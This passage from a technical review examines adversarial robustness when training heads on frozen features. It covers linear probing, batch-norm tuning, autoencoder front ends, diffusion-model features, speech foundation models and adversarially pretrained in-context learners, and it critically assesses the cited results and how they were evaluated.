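Such a prediction is useful because adversarial linear probing takes almost as long as full adversarial fine-tuning. Zhao and Bagchi (2025) timed both in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, using a Swin transformer on Caltech256. Clean linear probing took 0.71 hours and clean full fine-tuning took 2.26 hours. The adversarial versions took 11.98 and 13.50 hours, so freezing the features saved only 11% of the time. Nearly all the time goes into the attack, which must backpropagate through the whole network at every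 step even when its parameters are frozen. Replacing seven-step PGD with the one-step fast gradient sign method cut the time by about three quarters and lowered the linear head's robust accuracy by only about one point.

### Using the trained head as a starting point

In robust linear initialization, Hua and colleagues first freeze a robust network and adversarially train a linear head on it. Starting from this head, they then adversarially train the whole network or a few of its parameters. They train the head first because updating the network while the head is still random could distort the robust features.

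Averaged over the five datasets, starting full fine-tuning from the trained head instead of a random one raised robust accuracy under PGD from 40.04% to 46.25% and clean accuracy from 76.28% to 84.01%. The gain in robust accuracy came mostly from Stanford Dogs and Caltech256. On Stanford Dogs, fine-tuning left the linear probe's clean accuracy at 91.55% and raised its robust accuracy by only 0.12 points, so the 21-point advantage over a random head came from preserving the linear probe's accuracy. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning added more than 23 points to the linear probe's score, but starting from a random head gave nearly the same result.

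The linear head does not always have to be trained adversarially to help. On Caltech256, starting full fine-tuning from a clean linear head raised robust accuracy from 49.13% to 52.85%, more than half of the gain from an adversarially trained head, which reached 55.42%. On CIFAR-10, a clean head gave only 0.2 points of the 1.7-point gain.

The benefit was smaller when the second stage trained only a few internal parameters. Across full fine-tuning, adapters, LoRA and bias tuning, robust linear initialization raised average robust accuracy by 2.44 points and clean accuracy by 3.88 points. On the bird dataset, however, it lowered robust accuracy by 1.5 to 4.2 points for adapters, LoRA and bias tuning.

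Zhao and Bagchi repeated parts of this work with robust networks from the same source. Their Swin linear head had a robust accuracy of 35.19% on CIFAR-10, close to the earlier figure, but its 34.15% on Stanford Dogs was 11 points lower than before. At ε = 4/255 on Stanford Dogs, the linear head alone reached 68.96%, and full fine-tuning from that head lowered this to 64.64%. Full fine-tuning from a random head reached only 39.28%.

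### Why the tangent-feature result can still be true

Heads on standard features fail, yet Loo and colleagues report 76.15% for an adversarial head on a cleanly trained network. These results seem to conflict, but the two experiments have little in common beyond the frozen network and the adversarial training.

| | Hua and colleagues | Loo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen features | Penultimate | Tangent |
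| Trainable weights for CIFAR-10 | About 8,000 (ViT-B) or 10,000 (Swin-B) | Millions |
| Data used to train the features | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
| ε | 8/255 | 4/255 |
| Model under attack | Ordinary network | Linear model on tangent features |

The difference in features alone makes the results compatible. A network's tangent features include its penultimate features and others, so adversarial training can fail on the penultimate features and still succeed on the full set. The other differences could also have contributed, since the smaller ε makes the task easier and features trained on CIFAR-10 already separate its ten classes.

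The attack used for evaluation could matter just as much, as Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) inadvertently show in *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness*. They adversarially trained a linear head on a standard transformer's frozen features to tell airplanes from cars at ε = 8/255. Its robust accuracy was 73.46% under ten-step PGD, 65.76% under 20-step PGD, and 45.28% under the three AutoAttack components that work with two classes. Always giving the same answer would have scored 50%. A head can therefore score above 70% under ten-step PGD and still have no useful robustness.

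A head on penultimate features can do little to mislead an attack. When Zhao and Bagchi trained every parameter of a robust Swin transformer on a one-step attack at ε = 16/255, the network overfitted to that attack. Training only a linear head remained stable even at 32/255, which they suggest is because the head cannot alter the features. A head on tangent features cannot alter them either, but it has far more weights, and many of its features change in jumps.

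Comparing the two kinds of head on the same network would remove most of these differences. An experimenter could take a cleanly trained ResNet-18, use the same ε to adversarially train one head on its penultimate features and another on its tangent features, and run AutoAttack on both.

### Tuning a few parameters inside a standard network

One experiment suggests that a standard network contains robust information that its last layer cannot use. In *On Fragile Features and Batch Normalization in Adversarial Training*, Walter, Stutz and Schiele (2022) froze everything except the batch normalization layers in a 20-layer residual network trained on clean CIFAR-10 images. Each of these layers has running averages and a trainable scale and shift for every channel (the output of one filter). The scales and shifts make up 0.15% of the network's parameters.

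They trained with ten-step PGD at ε = 8/255 and tested with AutoAttack on 1,000 images. The table converts their error rates to accuracies.

| What adversarial training changed | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.9% | 0.2% |
| Running averages only | 93.6% | 0.1% |
| Scales and shifts only | 22.9% | 14.7% |
| Averages, scales and shifts | 70.3% | 29.5% |
| Averages, scales and shifts, with random filters | 56.7% | 2.0% |
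| Every parameter, from a random start | 82.3% | 41.6% |

Changing both the averages and the trainable parameters gave the network about 70% of the robust accuracy of full adversarial training but greatly reduced its clean accuracy. Training the first and last layers as well raised robust accuracy to 31.8%, but with 1,000 test images, an increase this small could be due to chance.

To see how the network had changed, Walter and colleagues combined each layer's normalization and scale into a single multiplier per channel:

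m = γ / √(σ² + c)

where γ is the trainable scale, σ² the channel's running variance and c a tiny constant. Adversarial tuning lowered the average multiplier in most layers. They take this as a sign that the network switches off some of its fragile channels and keeps the rest. With random filters the same training produced almost no robustness, so the clean training must have supplied something useful.

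Tuning these scales and shifts changes the features, so it is not head training. It still bears on the tangent-feature result, because the derivatives with respect to the scales and shifts are themselves tangent features. If tuning a few thousand such parameters can make a fragile network moderately robust under AutoAttack, a robust head on the tangent features is at least plausible. The evidence is indirect, because the parameters may have moved much too far for a linear approximation to hold.

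It is less clear which internal parameters are best to tune. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) compared seven fine-tuning methods on a standard ViT, but they trained only on clean images and tested with PGD at just ε = 1/255. They measured accuracy and robustness throughout training and scored each method by the area under the curve of its best combinations of the two.

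Bias tuning scored highest on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Compacter, a compressed form of adapter placed around the attention layers, scored highest on Caltech256, the bird dataset and Stanford Dogs. The paper concludes from this that harder tasks favour changes to the attention layers. But Compacter beat bias tuning by only 0.01 on each of these three datasets (0.34 against 0.33 on Caltech256, for example). Linear probing had the lowest score on three of the five datasets.

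When training stops may matter more than the choice of layers. On Caltech256, robust accuracy for several methods reached about 25% after 400 steps, then fell to about 10% as training continued. Clean training apparently first adapts the general features to the task and only later picks up fragile features that add the last few points of accuracy.

### Placing a robust autoencoder before the frozen network

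Liu and colleagues leave the standard network unchanged and train an autoencoder to process its input. The encoder turns an image into a short list of numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the image from them. The frozen transformer then classifies the rebuilt image through a linear head trained on clean data. For small images, the autoencoder has 18 million parameters, 6% as many as the transformer.

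Training the autoencoder requires no labels or access to the transformer. The loss combines a term that penalizes reconstruction error with an adversarial contrastive term, which is low when the encoder gives an image and its perturbed copy nearly the same representation but gives different images different representations. Because the image is rebuilt from its representation, an attack that doesn't change the representation doesn't change the rebuilt image.

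Their theorem makes this precise in much the same way as the bound of Nern and colleagues, which limits the damage by how far an attack moves the features. If g is the encoder, then

adversarial loss − clean loss ≤ M · E[ ‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖₂ ]

where δ is the worst perturbation of each image and M limits how fast the classification loss can change as the representation moves. For representations of length 1, the squared distance is 2 minus twice the cosine similarity, which the contrastive loss pushes towards 1. A similarity of 0.98 gives a distance of √0.04 = 0.2.

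The weak point is M, because it covers the decoder, the frozen transformer and the head together. Small changes in a standard transformer's input can greatly change its output, so M may be very large, and training the autoencoder does nothing to reduce it.

The measured results at ε = 8/255 are hard to interpret. For CIFAR-100, Liu and colleagues first fine-tuned the transformer on clean images.

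| Dataset and model | Clean accuracy | Ten-step PGD | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no autoencoder | 91.56% | 2.83% | 1.19% | 5.08% |
| CIFAR-10, robust autoencoder | 79.31% | 47.99% | 40.31% | 66.05% |
| CIFAR-100, no autoencoder | 81.11% | 6.15% | 4.39% | 9.79% |
| CIFAR-100, robust autoencoder | 80.14% | 58.26% | 56.59% | 18.25% |

AutoAttack includes improved versions of PGD, so accuracy should be lower under AutoAttack. But on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 66.05% under AutoAttack and only 40.31% under plain 20-step PGD, which suggests a problem with either the model's gradients or how the attack was run. The lower figure is the better estimate of robustness, though it may still be too high, since doubling the number of PGD steps had reduced accuracy by almost eight points. On CIFAR-100, AutoAttack was much more effective than PGD. It reduced the robust autoencoder's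 accuracy to 18.25%, about the same as the 18.48% of a plain autoencoder trained only to reconstruct images.

The layout also resembles that of the front-end models of Boytsov and colleagues, which kept high scores under PGD without any real robustness. The autoencoder's 12-point loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 suggests that it alters images far more than those front ends did, so it may permanently remove some perturbations. Training the autoencoder and head also took less time than adversarially fine-tuning the transformer, about 11 hours against 22 on a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

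## Clean heads on frozen diffusion-model features

In *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025) built image classifiers without adversarial examples at any stage. They froze a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, and trained a small head on its activations using clean images. Several of these classifiers kept more than a third of their accuracy under some attacks that reduce a standard network's accuracy almost to zero. But the classifiers add random noise to every image they classify, and an attack that accounts for this noise lowers their accuracy much further.

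### From a noisy image to a class

A diffusion model learns from images mixed with Gaussian noise. At timestep t, the noisy version of an image x₀ is

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · z

where z is a fresh draw of standard normal noise and ᾱ_t falls from almost 1 towards 0 as t increases. The network receives x_t and t and learns to predict z, which requires no labels.

To classify an image, Yagoda and colleagues add the amount of noise for a fixed timestep t and pass the result through the frozen network once. They average one block's activations over regions of the image to get a fixed-size vector. The head is a single linear layer or a single self-attention layer, which they trained for 20 epochs on CIFAR-10.

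The timestep determines how much detail the noise hides. Under the original schedule for the type of diffusion model they used on CIFAR-10, the noise has a standard deviation of about 6 on the 0–255 colour scale at t = 10, 22 at t = 50 and 39 at t = 90.

### An ensemble that scored higher than its parts

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under six attacks. APGD is AutoAttack's adaptive version of PGD. The last row is a standard vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-10.

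| Classifier | Clean | One-step | PGD, 20 steps | CW | FAB | APGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear head, block 8, t = 30 | 77% | 64.9% | 49.2% | 37.0% | 74.1% | 40.9% | 5% |
| Linear head, block 8, t = 10 | 81% | 72.4% | 60.6% | 23.9% | 77.0% | 59.6% | 4% |
| Linear head, block 7, t = 10 | 82% | 39.1% | 5.6% | 51.0% | 76.8% | 6.9% | 5% |
| Attention head, block 8, t = 50 | 81% | 47.5% | 34.1% | 77.4% | 78.8% | 33.4% | 46% |
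| Attention head, block 8, t = 90 | 73% | 48.0% | 39.4% | 72.4% | 72.8% | 44.4% | 56% |
| Attention head, block 7, t = 90 | 71% | 44.1% | 34.8% | 69.8% | 69.8% | 41.1% | 53% |
| Vision transformer | 97.9% | 44.0% | 0.3% | 19.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The paper does not state ε for these tests, so the scores are hard to compare with those of other studies. The scores are also inconsistent with one another. The attention head at t = 50 had 33.4% accuracy under APGD and 46% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack includes APGD, so for a deterministic model tested on the same images with the same ε, accuracy under AutoAttack cannot be higher than under APGD alone. The other two attention heads also scored about 12 points higher under AutoAttack.

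Randomness can produce such a result. A model that adds fresh noise may misclassify an image on one draw and classify it correctly on the next. An attack that stops at the first wrong answer may therefore keep a weak example that fails on a second test. This would also explain why FAB broke the vision transformer completely but lowered the accuracy of each diffusion head by only about five points or less. FAB minimizes the perturbation, and one that barely crosses the decision boundary under one draw of noise will often fall short under another.

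Chance may have contributed to the reversal. The clean and AutoAttack scores for the diffusion heads are all whole percentages, as they would be if the test used 100 images. A score near 50% would then have a standard error of five points. But *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) reports a similar reversal for another diffusion-based defence. PGD with averaged gradients succeeded more often than AutoAttack, and the gap widened as the defence added more noise.

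AutoAttack was much more effective against the linear heads, leaving them with only 4% or 5% accuracy. At t = 10, the head on block 8 had seemed 55 points more robust than the head on block 7 under 20-step PGD, but this advantage disappeared under AutoAttack. The attention heads' higher scores may come from extra noise rather than the attention layer, because all three use t = 50 or 90, while all three linear heads use t = 10 or 30.

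A ten-step PGD attack left every diffusion head within one point of its clean accuracy. But the vision transformer also kept 52% accuracy under that attack and only 0.3% after 20 steps, so ten steps were evidently too few to show whether the heads were robust. The ImageNet results use only ten-step PGD, which reduced a linear head's accuracy from 61.9% to 46.3% and an attention head's from 74.3% to 39.0%.

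Huang and colleagues re-evaluated the attention head at t = 50 with expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages gradients over the random noise. The head's robust accuracy fell from the reported 46.0% to 17.3%. This test takes relatively little compute for frozen features because each draw of noise needs only one forward and one backward pass through the diffusion model.

The same paper by Yagoda and colleagues reports another suspicious result for object detectors on frozen diffusion features. One detector had a mean average precision (a standard accuracy score for detection) of 58.5% on clean images and between 25.6% and 30.6% under three attacks. The adversarially trained version scored 57.0% on clean images and between 56.3% and 57.2% under the same attacks. When attacks have almost no effect, they are more likely to have failed than the detector is to be perfectly robust.

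### How random noise misleads an attack

In a simplified version of the problem, the score of the correct class is (m + n)·x, where m is a fixed vector of length 1 and n is a random vector of length 3 that changes every time the model runs. In high dimensions, independent random vectors are almost perpendicular to each other and to m. The attacker wants to lower the score and may move x by a Euclidean distance of 1.

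1. The attacker runs the model once and gets the gradient m + n₁, which has length √(1 + 9) = 3.16. Most of it is n₁, which belongs to that one draw.
2. The attacker moves x by a distance of 1 against this gradient.
3. The model then classifies the new image with a fresh draw n₂. The movement along n₁ has almost no effect on this score, and the movement along m lowers it by only 1/3.16 = 0.32.

Averaging ten gradients with EOT leaves a random part of length 3/√10 = 0.95, and the attack lowers the score by 0.73. Averaging 100 gradients lowers the score by 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. PGD averages out some of the noise even without EOT, because it uses fresh noise at every step, but its early steps may already have moved the input in a poor direction.

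An attacker who knows which noise the model will use can move against m + n₂ and lower the score by 3.16, more than three times what perfect averaging achieves. EOT therefore corrects the attacker's estimate of the average gradient but does not measure how fragile the model is under any one noise draw.

Experiments on diffusion purification show both effects. In this defence, a diffusion model adds noise to an image and removes it, and then an ordinary classifier labels the result. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, tested four such systems on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under 20-step PGD was 12 to 13 points lower in every case when the attack averaged ten gradients per step instead of using one. For DiffPure, the best-known system, it fell from 69.04% to 55.96%. In further tests on two of the systems, an attacker who knew all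 the random draws removed most of the robustness.

*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) collects robustness estimates for diffusion purification that fall in the same way. DiffPure's robust accuracy was 70.64% under AutoAttack in the original evaluation, 46.84% under PGD with EOT in a later one, and 16.8% when the attacker knew the noise. Liu and Wei also measured how strongly the noise affects the output. The changes that purification made to a single image had an average correlation of only 0.22 across different noise draws, but with the noise fixed, the changes to slightly different versions of the image had a correlation of 0.93.

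Researchers disagree about whether the attacker should know the noise. *Stochastic Security* (2020) argues that a fair test should treat the model's average output over many draws as the classifier, because that average is a deterministic function. This approach suits a deployed system whose random draws are secret. But secrecy is irrelevant to how robust the frozen features are, so fixing the noise gives a clearer measure of their robustness.

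### What remains without the randomness

The classifiers of Yagoda and colleagues looked more robust with more noise. For attention heads on block 8, accuracy under 20-step PGD was 2% at t = 10, 25% at t = 30 and 39% at t = 90, while clean accuracy fell from 88% to 85% and then 73%. The noise might hide fragile details from the head, or it might only make the gradients less useful to the attacker, and tests with random noise cannot easily distinguish the two.

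Huang and colleagues therefore fixed the noise and attacked a linear head on a different CIFAR-10 diffusion model, EDM. The head resisted small perturbations better than a standard network did, but at larger ε it was much less robust than an adversarially trained network. They concluded that diffusion features still need robust training to be competitive.

An earlier experiment also found little robustness at moderate ε. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear head on averaged activations from a frozen diffusion model, using clean CIFAR-10 images. Under the randomized version of AutoAttack at ε = 4/255, the head had 3.4% accuracy, compared with 0.0% for a ResNet-18 trained normally with labels. A head on a model trained to fill in hidden parts of images had 2.3% accuracy, and one on features from contrastive learning had 0.2%. The diffusion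 and fill-in models use randomness when they encode an image, unlike the contrastive model, so their small advantages may partly reflect imperfect attacks.

### Why denoising may help

Gaussian noise is equally strong at every spatial frequency, but natural images have most of their contrast at low frequencies, in broad shapes and gradual changes of colour. Noise therefore hides fine detail first. Training on noisy images encourages a network to rely on the coarser patterns that remain visible. An attacker would then have to change those patterns to change the network's features.

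To test this, Huang and colleagues attacked three CIFAR-10 classifiers with 20-step PGD and measured which frequencies the perturbations contained. The perturbations against the diffusion features had less high-frequency content than those against a standard network and resembled those against an adversarially trained one. This result was not guaranteed, because earlier work had found that another method of learning to reconstruct images, from partly hidden inputs, made networks rely more on middle and high frequencies.

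Attacks moved the diffusion features less than the standard network's features, measured after scaling both to length 1. The diffusion features were also spread more evenly over the sphere of possible directions, which suggests that they preserve more of the differences between images. Adversarial training also reduced the movement, but it made the features less diverse.

A diffusion model with fixed noise can also shrink perturbations in its output. Liu and Wei found that purification with fixed noise reduced the radius of a small region around an image from 1.00 to 0.24. With fresh noise for each image, the radius grew to 3.28. Models that compressed the region more were also more robust in fixed-noise tests. Liu and Wei measured the purified image, not the internal activations that a head would use, so their results support the explanation only indirectly.

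Random noise is much easier for a network to cope with than an attack. Huang and colleagues extract features at a noise level of about 13 steps on the 255-step colour scale. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, this noise has a length of about 2.8 over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, while an attack at ε = 8/255 has a length of at most 1.7. But the noise is spread over all directions, with a standard deviation of only 0.05 along any one of them, and an attacker can put nearly the whole 1.7 into the most harmful direction. Denoising can therefore teach a network to ignore noise that is longer than an attack and still leave it vulnerable to the attack.

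### Using the features as a training signal

Huang and colleagues did not use the frozen features as the classifier's input. They adversarially trained a separate network and used the diffusion features to guide it. For each training image, the classifier receives the adversarial version and the frozen diffusion model receives the original with a little noise. A small projection network P maps the classifier's features h into the diffusion model's feature space, and training minimizes

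adversarial loss − λ · cosine similarity( P(h(x + δ)), φ(x_t) )

with λ = 1.2 in the main experiments. The second term rewards the classifier for keeping its features close to the diffusion features even under attack. After training, the diffusion model and the projection are no longer needed, so the classifier is deterministic and standard attacks apply.

The table shows accuracy without and with this extra term. Robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack, with ε = 8/255 for the CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet.

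| Dataset and network | Synthetic images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, wide residual network | None | 84.62% → 89.18% | 55.27% → 57.71% |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformer | 50 million | 94.35% → 95.13% | 71.31% → 72.03% |
| CIFAR-100, wide residual network | 1 million | 68.34% → 69.85% | 35.72% → 36.27% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt | 4 million | 74.40% → 76.30% | 54.34% → 56.42% |

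Robust accuracy rose modestly. Clean accuracy also rose, though adversarial training usually lowers it. The extra term lengthened training by about 4% on the CIFAR datasets and 13% on ImageNet.

To test whether exposure to noise was enough, Huang and colleagues trained the same type of encoder to classify noisy images rather than denoise them. It was about as accurate as a linear head on the diffusion features. But when they used it to guide adversarial training with one million synthetic images, robust accuracy was 62.62%, compared with 64.09% with the diffusion features and 63.35% with no guide. This guide also made the classifier more sensitive to middle and high frequencies. The benefit of the diffusion features therefore seems to come from learning to denoise, not just from seeing noisy images.

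Unfreezing the diffusion encoder and training it adversarially together with a head, without synthetic images, gave 87.77% clean and 55.76% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. That is slightly better than ordinary adversarial training of the wide residual network, but two points less robust than training the same wide residual network with the diffusion features as a guide.

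## Adversarial pretraining followed by clean adaptation: speech models and in-context learning

One round of adversarial training can also help with later tasks that have only a few examples each (few-shot learning). *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Learning* (2019) reports that its adversarially trained models were most robust when the feature map stayed fixed and only the last layer was retrained for the new task.

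Two papers from October 2026 extend this approach beyond a linear head on one fixed feature vector. The first also adjusts the mix of a frozen speech model's layers for each new task. In the second, a frozen transformer computes the head from labelled examples in its input, so the head needs no training.

### Why a stable last layer is not enough

Different speech tasks work best with different layers of a pretrained model. The standard test protocol, described in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Speech Foundation Models* (2024), therefore freezes the model and lets each task learn a weighted sum of all its hidden layers. Mousavi, Sherafat and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization*, use a version with a linear head:

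z(x) = Σ αₗ·qₗ(x), scores = W·z(x) + b

Here qₗ(x) contains the activations of layer l, averaged over time and rescaled. The weights αₗ are nonnegative and sum to 1. This is still a linear head on the concatenated qₗ(x), but the block of weights for layer l must equal αₗW. Because α and W multiply each other, training them together is not a convex problem.

Suppose an attack moves the last layer's features by 0.1 and a middle layer's by 1.0. A task that uses only the last layer is well protected, but if a task weights the two layers equally, its features can move by up to 0.55. Clean training sets the weights only for accuracy, so it may give the unstable layer a large weight. But if the attack can't move any layer by more than 0.3, it can't move any weighted average of the layers by more than 0.3 either. Mousavi and colleagues therefore stabilize all the layers before the weights are trained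 for any task.

They measure the drift dₗ of each layer, which is the average squared change in its activations under attack, relative to their normal size. The attack used in training maximizes a smooth version of the largest drift among the L layers:

(1/β)·log( (1/L)·Σ exp(β·dₗ) )

With their setting of β = 30, two layers with drifts of 0.5 and 0.1 give 0.48, close to the larger value. Drifts of 0.005 and 0.001 give 0.0031, close to their average. Training therefore concentrates on the layers with the largest drift while that drift is large, and treats the layers more equally as it shrinks.

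A second term penalizes changes to the activations on clean recordings. Without it, the model could reduce the drift by giving every recording nearly the same features. This stage takes three epochs on 100 hours of unlabelled speech.

### Results on four speech tasks

Mousavi and colleagues tested the large versions of Wav2Vec2, HuBERT and WavLM on recognizing keywords, the intent of a spoken command, the identity of a speaker, and which of four emotions a speaker expressed. The attacker could add any waveform that kept the signal-to-noise ratio at or above 30 decibels, which limits the waveform's Euclidean length to 3.2% of the recording's.

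The table gives robust accuracy for Wav2Vec2, and the last column gives clean accuracy averaged over the tasks. In every row except the last, the model stays frozen while the head is trained on the new task.

| Training | Keywords | Intents | Speakers | Emotions | Mean clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, clean head | 5.5% | 2.7% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 86.1% |
| Last layer stabilized, clean head | 38.2% | 36.1% | 15.6% | 9.8% | 83.2% |
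| All layers stabilized, clean head | 62.2% | 61.0% | 34.8% | 26.5% | 84.0% |
| All layers stabilized, refined clean head | 67.4% | 66.7% | 37.7% | 29.6% | 82.9% |
| All layers stabilized, adversarial head | 71.8% | 69.0% | 39.8% | 31.8% | 80.9% |
| Whole model trained adversarially on each task | 82.9% | 77.5% | 53.0% | 38.7% | 81.6% |

Most of the robustness comes from the features. With a clean head, stabilizing all the layers raised the average from 2.4% to 46.1%, while stabilizing only the last layer raised it to 24.9%. The last-layer version had the most stable final layer in the intent task, but its earlier layers drifted more than those of the other versions at most depths. Testing a head that uses only the final layer would show how much of the shortfall comes from mixing layers, but Mousavi and colleagues do not report this test.

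The emotion scores are less impressive than they look, since always naming the most common of the four emotions would score at least 25%.

The refined head in the fourth row uses no adversarial examples. Nern and colleagues count a prediction as safe if the features move less than their distance to the nearest decision boundary. Cross-entropy training does not directly increase that distance, because scaling up the weights can lower the loss instead. Mousavi and colleagues keep α fixed and continue training W and b on clean recordings, adding a reward for a smoothed version of the distance.

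Across the three models and four tasks, this refinement raised robust accuracy by 4.0 points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.1. Training the head adversarially raised robust accuracy by a further 2.7 points and lowered clean accuracy by a further 2.1. Refinement on clean data therefore achieved about 60% of the robust accuracy gain available from adversarial head training. The refined heads averaged 54.0% robust accuracy on HuBERT and 55.3% on WavLM, compared with about 3% for clean heads on the original models.

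In tests of the method's components on Wav2Vec2, including every layer mattered more than concentrating on the worst ones. Minimizing the plain average drift raised robust accuracy by 39.3 points over the original model, compared with 43.8 for the smooth maximum. Removing the penalty on clean changes reduced the movement of the mixed features by 93%, more than any other version, but robust accuracy then rose by only 13.5 points and clean accuracy fell by 20.8, since stable features are of little use if they no longer separate the classes.

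### How strong the speech attacks were

Attackers do not always know how a task mixes the layers. In *Characterizing the adversarial vulnerability of speech self-supervised learning* (2021), they attack the plain average of each layer's features instead. Mousavi and colleagues give the attacker the exact mixture and head, and count a recording as robust only if it withstands four attacks:

| Attack on Wav2Vec2 with refined head | Keywords | Intents | Speakers | Emotions |
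|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the cross-entropy loss | 69.5% | 73.1% | 40.5% | 34.7% |
| Reduce the distance to the nearest boundary | 68.4% | 68.3% | 42.2% | 32.1% |
| Move the mixed features as far as possible | 76.7% | 84.6% | 51.8% | 44.3% |
| Shape the noise to be hard to hear | 79.5% | 86.3% | 53.0% | 45.8% |
| All four combined | 67.4% | 66.7% | 37.7% | 29.6% |

The attack that moves the features furthest is much weaker than the two attacks that target the decision, because a large movement may not be towards a decision boundary.

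All four attacks use gradients and run for 50 steps with two restarts. More steps and restarts did not lower accuracy further, but the front-end models of Boytsov and colleagues also withstood 50 steps of PGD without being robust. An attack without gradients, or one that transfers examples from the original speech model, would be a useful check. The three runs behind each score share one stabilized model, so they do not show how much the results would vary if the model were stabilized again.

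That stage took 18.9 hours on one graphics processor, and refining a head took 0.37 hours per task. Adversarially training the whole model took 10.7 hours per task. Excluding the initial clean training of each head, the shared approach takes less total time when there are two or more tasks, though its average robust accuracy on Wav2Vec2 is 12.6 points lower.

### A transformer that computes its own head

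In in-context learning, a transformer receives labelled examples of a new task, called demonstrations, followed by an unlabelled query. It predicts the query's label without any change to its parameters. Theorists often study linear transformers, whose attention layers omit the usual softmax function. With the demonstrations D held fixed, the output in these studies is linear in the query x:

f(x) = w(D)·x

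The frozen network thus replaces the training algorithm, turning the demonstrations into a head w(D) that acts directly on the query. The attacker can change the query but not the demonstrations, so the dual-norm formula gives the strongest attack exactly.

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2025), in *Adversarially Pretrained Transformers May Be Universally Robust In-Context Learners*, analysed a single-layer transformer under ℓ∞ attacks. Each pretraining task has many weak features and one strong feature, whose position differs between tasks. Clean pretraining produces a head that weights all features equally. With a suitable ε, adversarial pretraining produces one that weights each feature by how strongly it follows the label in the demonstrations. A feature of size s then contributes about s² to the score, so strong features count for much more.

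If strong features have size 160/255 and weak ones 8/255, the ratio is 20. Ignoring constant factors, an attack the size of the weak features defeats the clean transformer once there are 20 weak features for every strong one, while the adversarial transformer withstands it with up to 20² = 400 weak features per strong one. When the attack is too strong, the best single-layer transformer outputs zero for every input, even though a simple nonlinear rule would still be robust on all the pretraining tasks.

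These guarantees concern only the average margin under attack, which can be positive for a poor classifier. If 10% of inputs have a margin of 10 and the rest have −1, the average is 0.1 but the accuracy is 10%.

### The best possible robust error

Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, proves a result about the error itself, for transformers with several layers. An input with label y = ±1 is

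x = y·U·a

where a is a Gaussian vector with mean μ and covariance Σ, and U is a rotation or reflection chosen at random for each task. The two classes are therefore Gaussian clouds on opposite sides of the origin. All tasks share μ and Σ, and differ only in how U orients the clouds. The attacker may move the query by a Euclidean distance of up to ρ.

The robust error of a classifier is the probability that some permitted perturbation makes it wrong. The robust Bayes error is the lowest robust error that any classifier could achieve, even one that knew U, μ and Σ exactly. If ρ is smaller than the length of μ, a linear head achieves it:

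w = U(Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, where τ solves τ·‖(Σ + τI)⁻¹μ‖₂ = ρ

Without an attack, τ is zero and the formula gives the best clean head. A larger ρ means a larger τ, which reduces the weight on features that are useful mainly because they vary little.

Suppose, for example, that U leaves the coordinates unchanged, μ = (2, 0.5), the variances are 4 and 0.25, and ρ = 0.566. Then τ = 1, and the two heads compare as follows:

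| Head | Weights | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best clean head | (0.5, 2) | 92.1% | 72.2% |
| Best robust head | (0.4, 0.4) | 88.7% | 79.5% |

The robust Bayes error is 20.5%. The clean head relies mostly on the second feature, which is precise but has a mean of only 0.5, and the attacker can shift it by more than that.

### Why adversarial pretraining reaches it

Kumano proves that, after adversarial pretraining on T tasks with N demonstrations each, the transformer's robust error on a new task exceeds the robust Bayes error by at most a constant times

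1/√T + 1/N

with high probability. The demonstrations are clean, and nothing is retrained. A transformer pretrained on clean queries generally keeps a fixed gap above the robust Bayes error, even with unlimited tasks and demonstrations.

The proof first shows that the network can represent the right head. With many demonstrations, the average of y·x is Uμ and the average of xxᵀ is U(Σ + μμᵀ)Uᵀ. One layer can produce a multiple of the first average, and each further layer can multiply the result by the second. After L layers, the network can combine μ, Σμ and so on up to Σᴸ⁻¹μ, all rotated by U. In the example, Σμ = (8, 0.125), and 0.84μ − 0.16Σμ = (0.4, 0.4), so two layers are enough. In general, the theorem requires at least r layers, where r is the number of different variances among the directions that contribute to μ.

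Pretraining then determines the combination. If h is the head before rotation by U, its adversarial loss is the average of ℓ(h·a − ρ‖h‖₂). This loss has a single minimum, at a multiple of the best robust head. With ρ = 0, the minimum is at a multiple of the best clean head. More data therefore brings a cleanly pretrained transformer closer to the clean head rather than the robust one, unless r = 1. In that case the two heads point in the same direction, so clean pretraining is enough.

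The theorem assumes that pretraining finds the lowest possible training loss. The loss is convex in h but not in the parameters of a transformer with several layers, so training could stop at a higher loss. Kumano proves that gradient descent with very small steps reaches the lowest loss in a special case with two layers and r of at most 2, where training changes only one matrix in the last layer.

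### The cost in accuracy and examples

Robustness lowers clean accuracy for the same reason. When r is at least 2, the robust head differs from the best clean head, even with unlimited data. In the example, this difference lowers clean accuracy by 3.4 points.

Robust prediction can also need many more demonstrations than clean prediction. Suppose there are 10,000 features with variance 1, μ has length 100, and the attacker can reduce the margin by 99. Averaging 100 demonstrations gives a head tilted about 0.1 radians away from μ, which lowers the average margin by about 0.5. This is a small loss from the clean margin of 100, but it is half of the margin of 1 that remains under attack. Kumano proves that in such settings the number of demonstrations needed for robust prediction grows like √d, while one is enough for clean prediction.

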